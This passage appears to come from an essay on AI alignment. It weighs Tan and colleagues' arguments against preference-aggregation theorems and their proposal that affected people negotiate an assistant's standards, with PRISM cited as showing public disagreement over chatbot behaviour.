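Tan and colleagues reply that real people don't fit the assumptions. Someone choosing between two careers may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good, so no single number can describe her preferences. The theorem also doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Deciding how much one person's annoyance at a refusal should count against another person's injury requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the preferences alone.

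But somebody also has to decide what makes a good assistant. Tan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and think it would be easier to agree on a few principles than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where an AI affects only its user, different people could have systems with different standards. They also suggest that, where negotiation is impractical, developers could use standards that people would agree to if they did negotiate.

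That last suggestion makes it easy for developers to conclude that the public would agree with them. PRISM's participants disagreed about what a good assistant is, including whether a chatbot should seem human and how often it should refuse requests. To find out whether people accepted its standards, a developer would still have to ask them, and some people's answers would reflect the kind of person they wanted to be.
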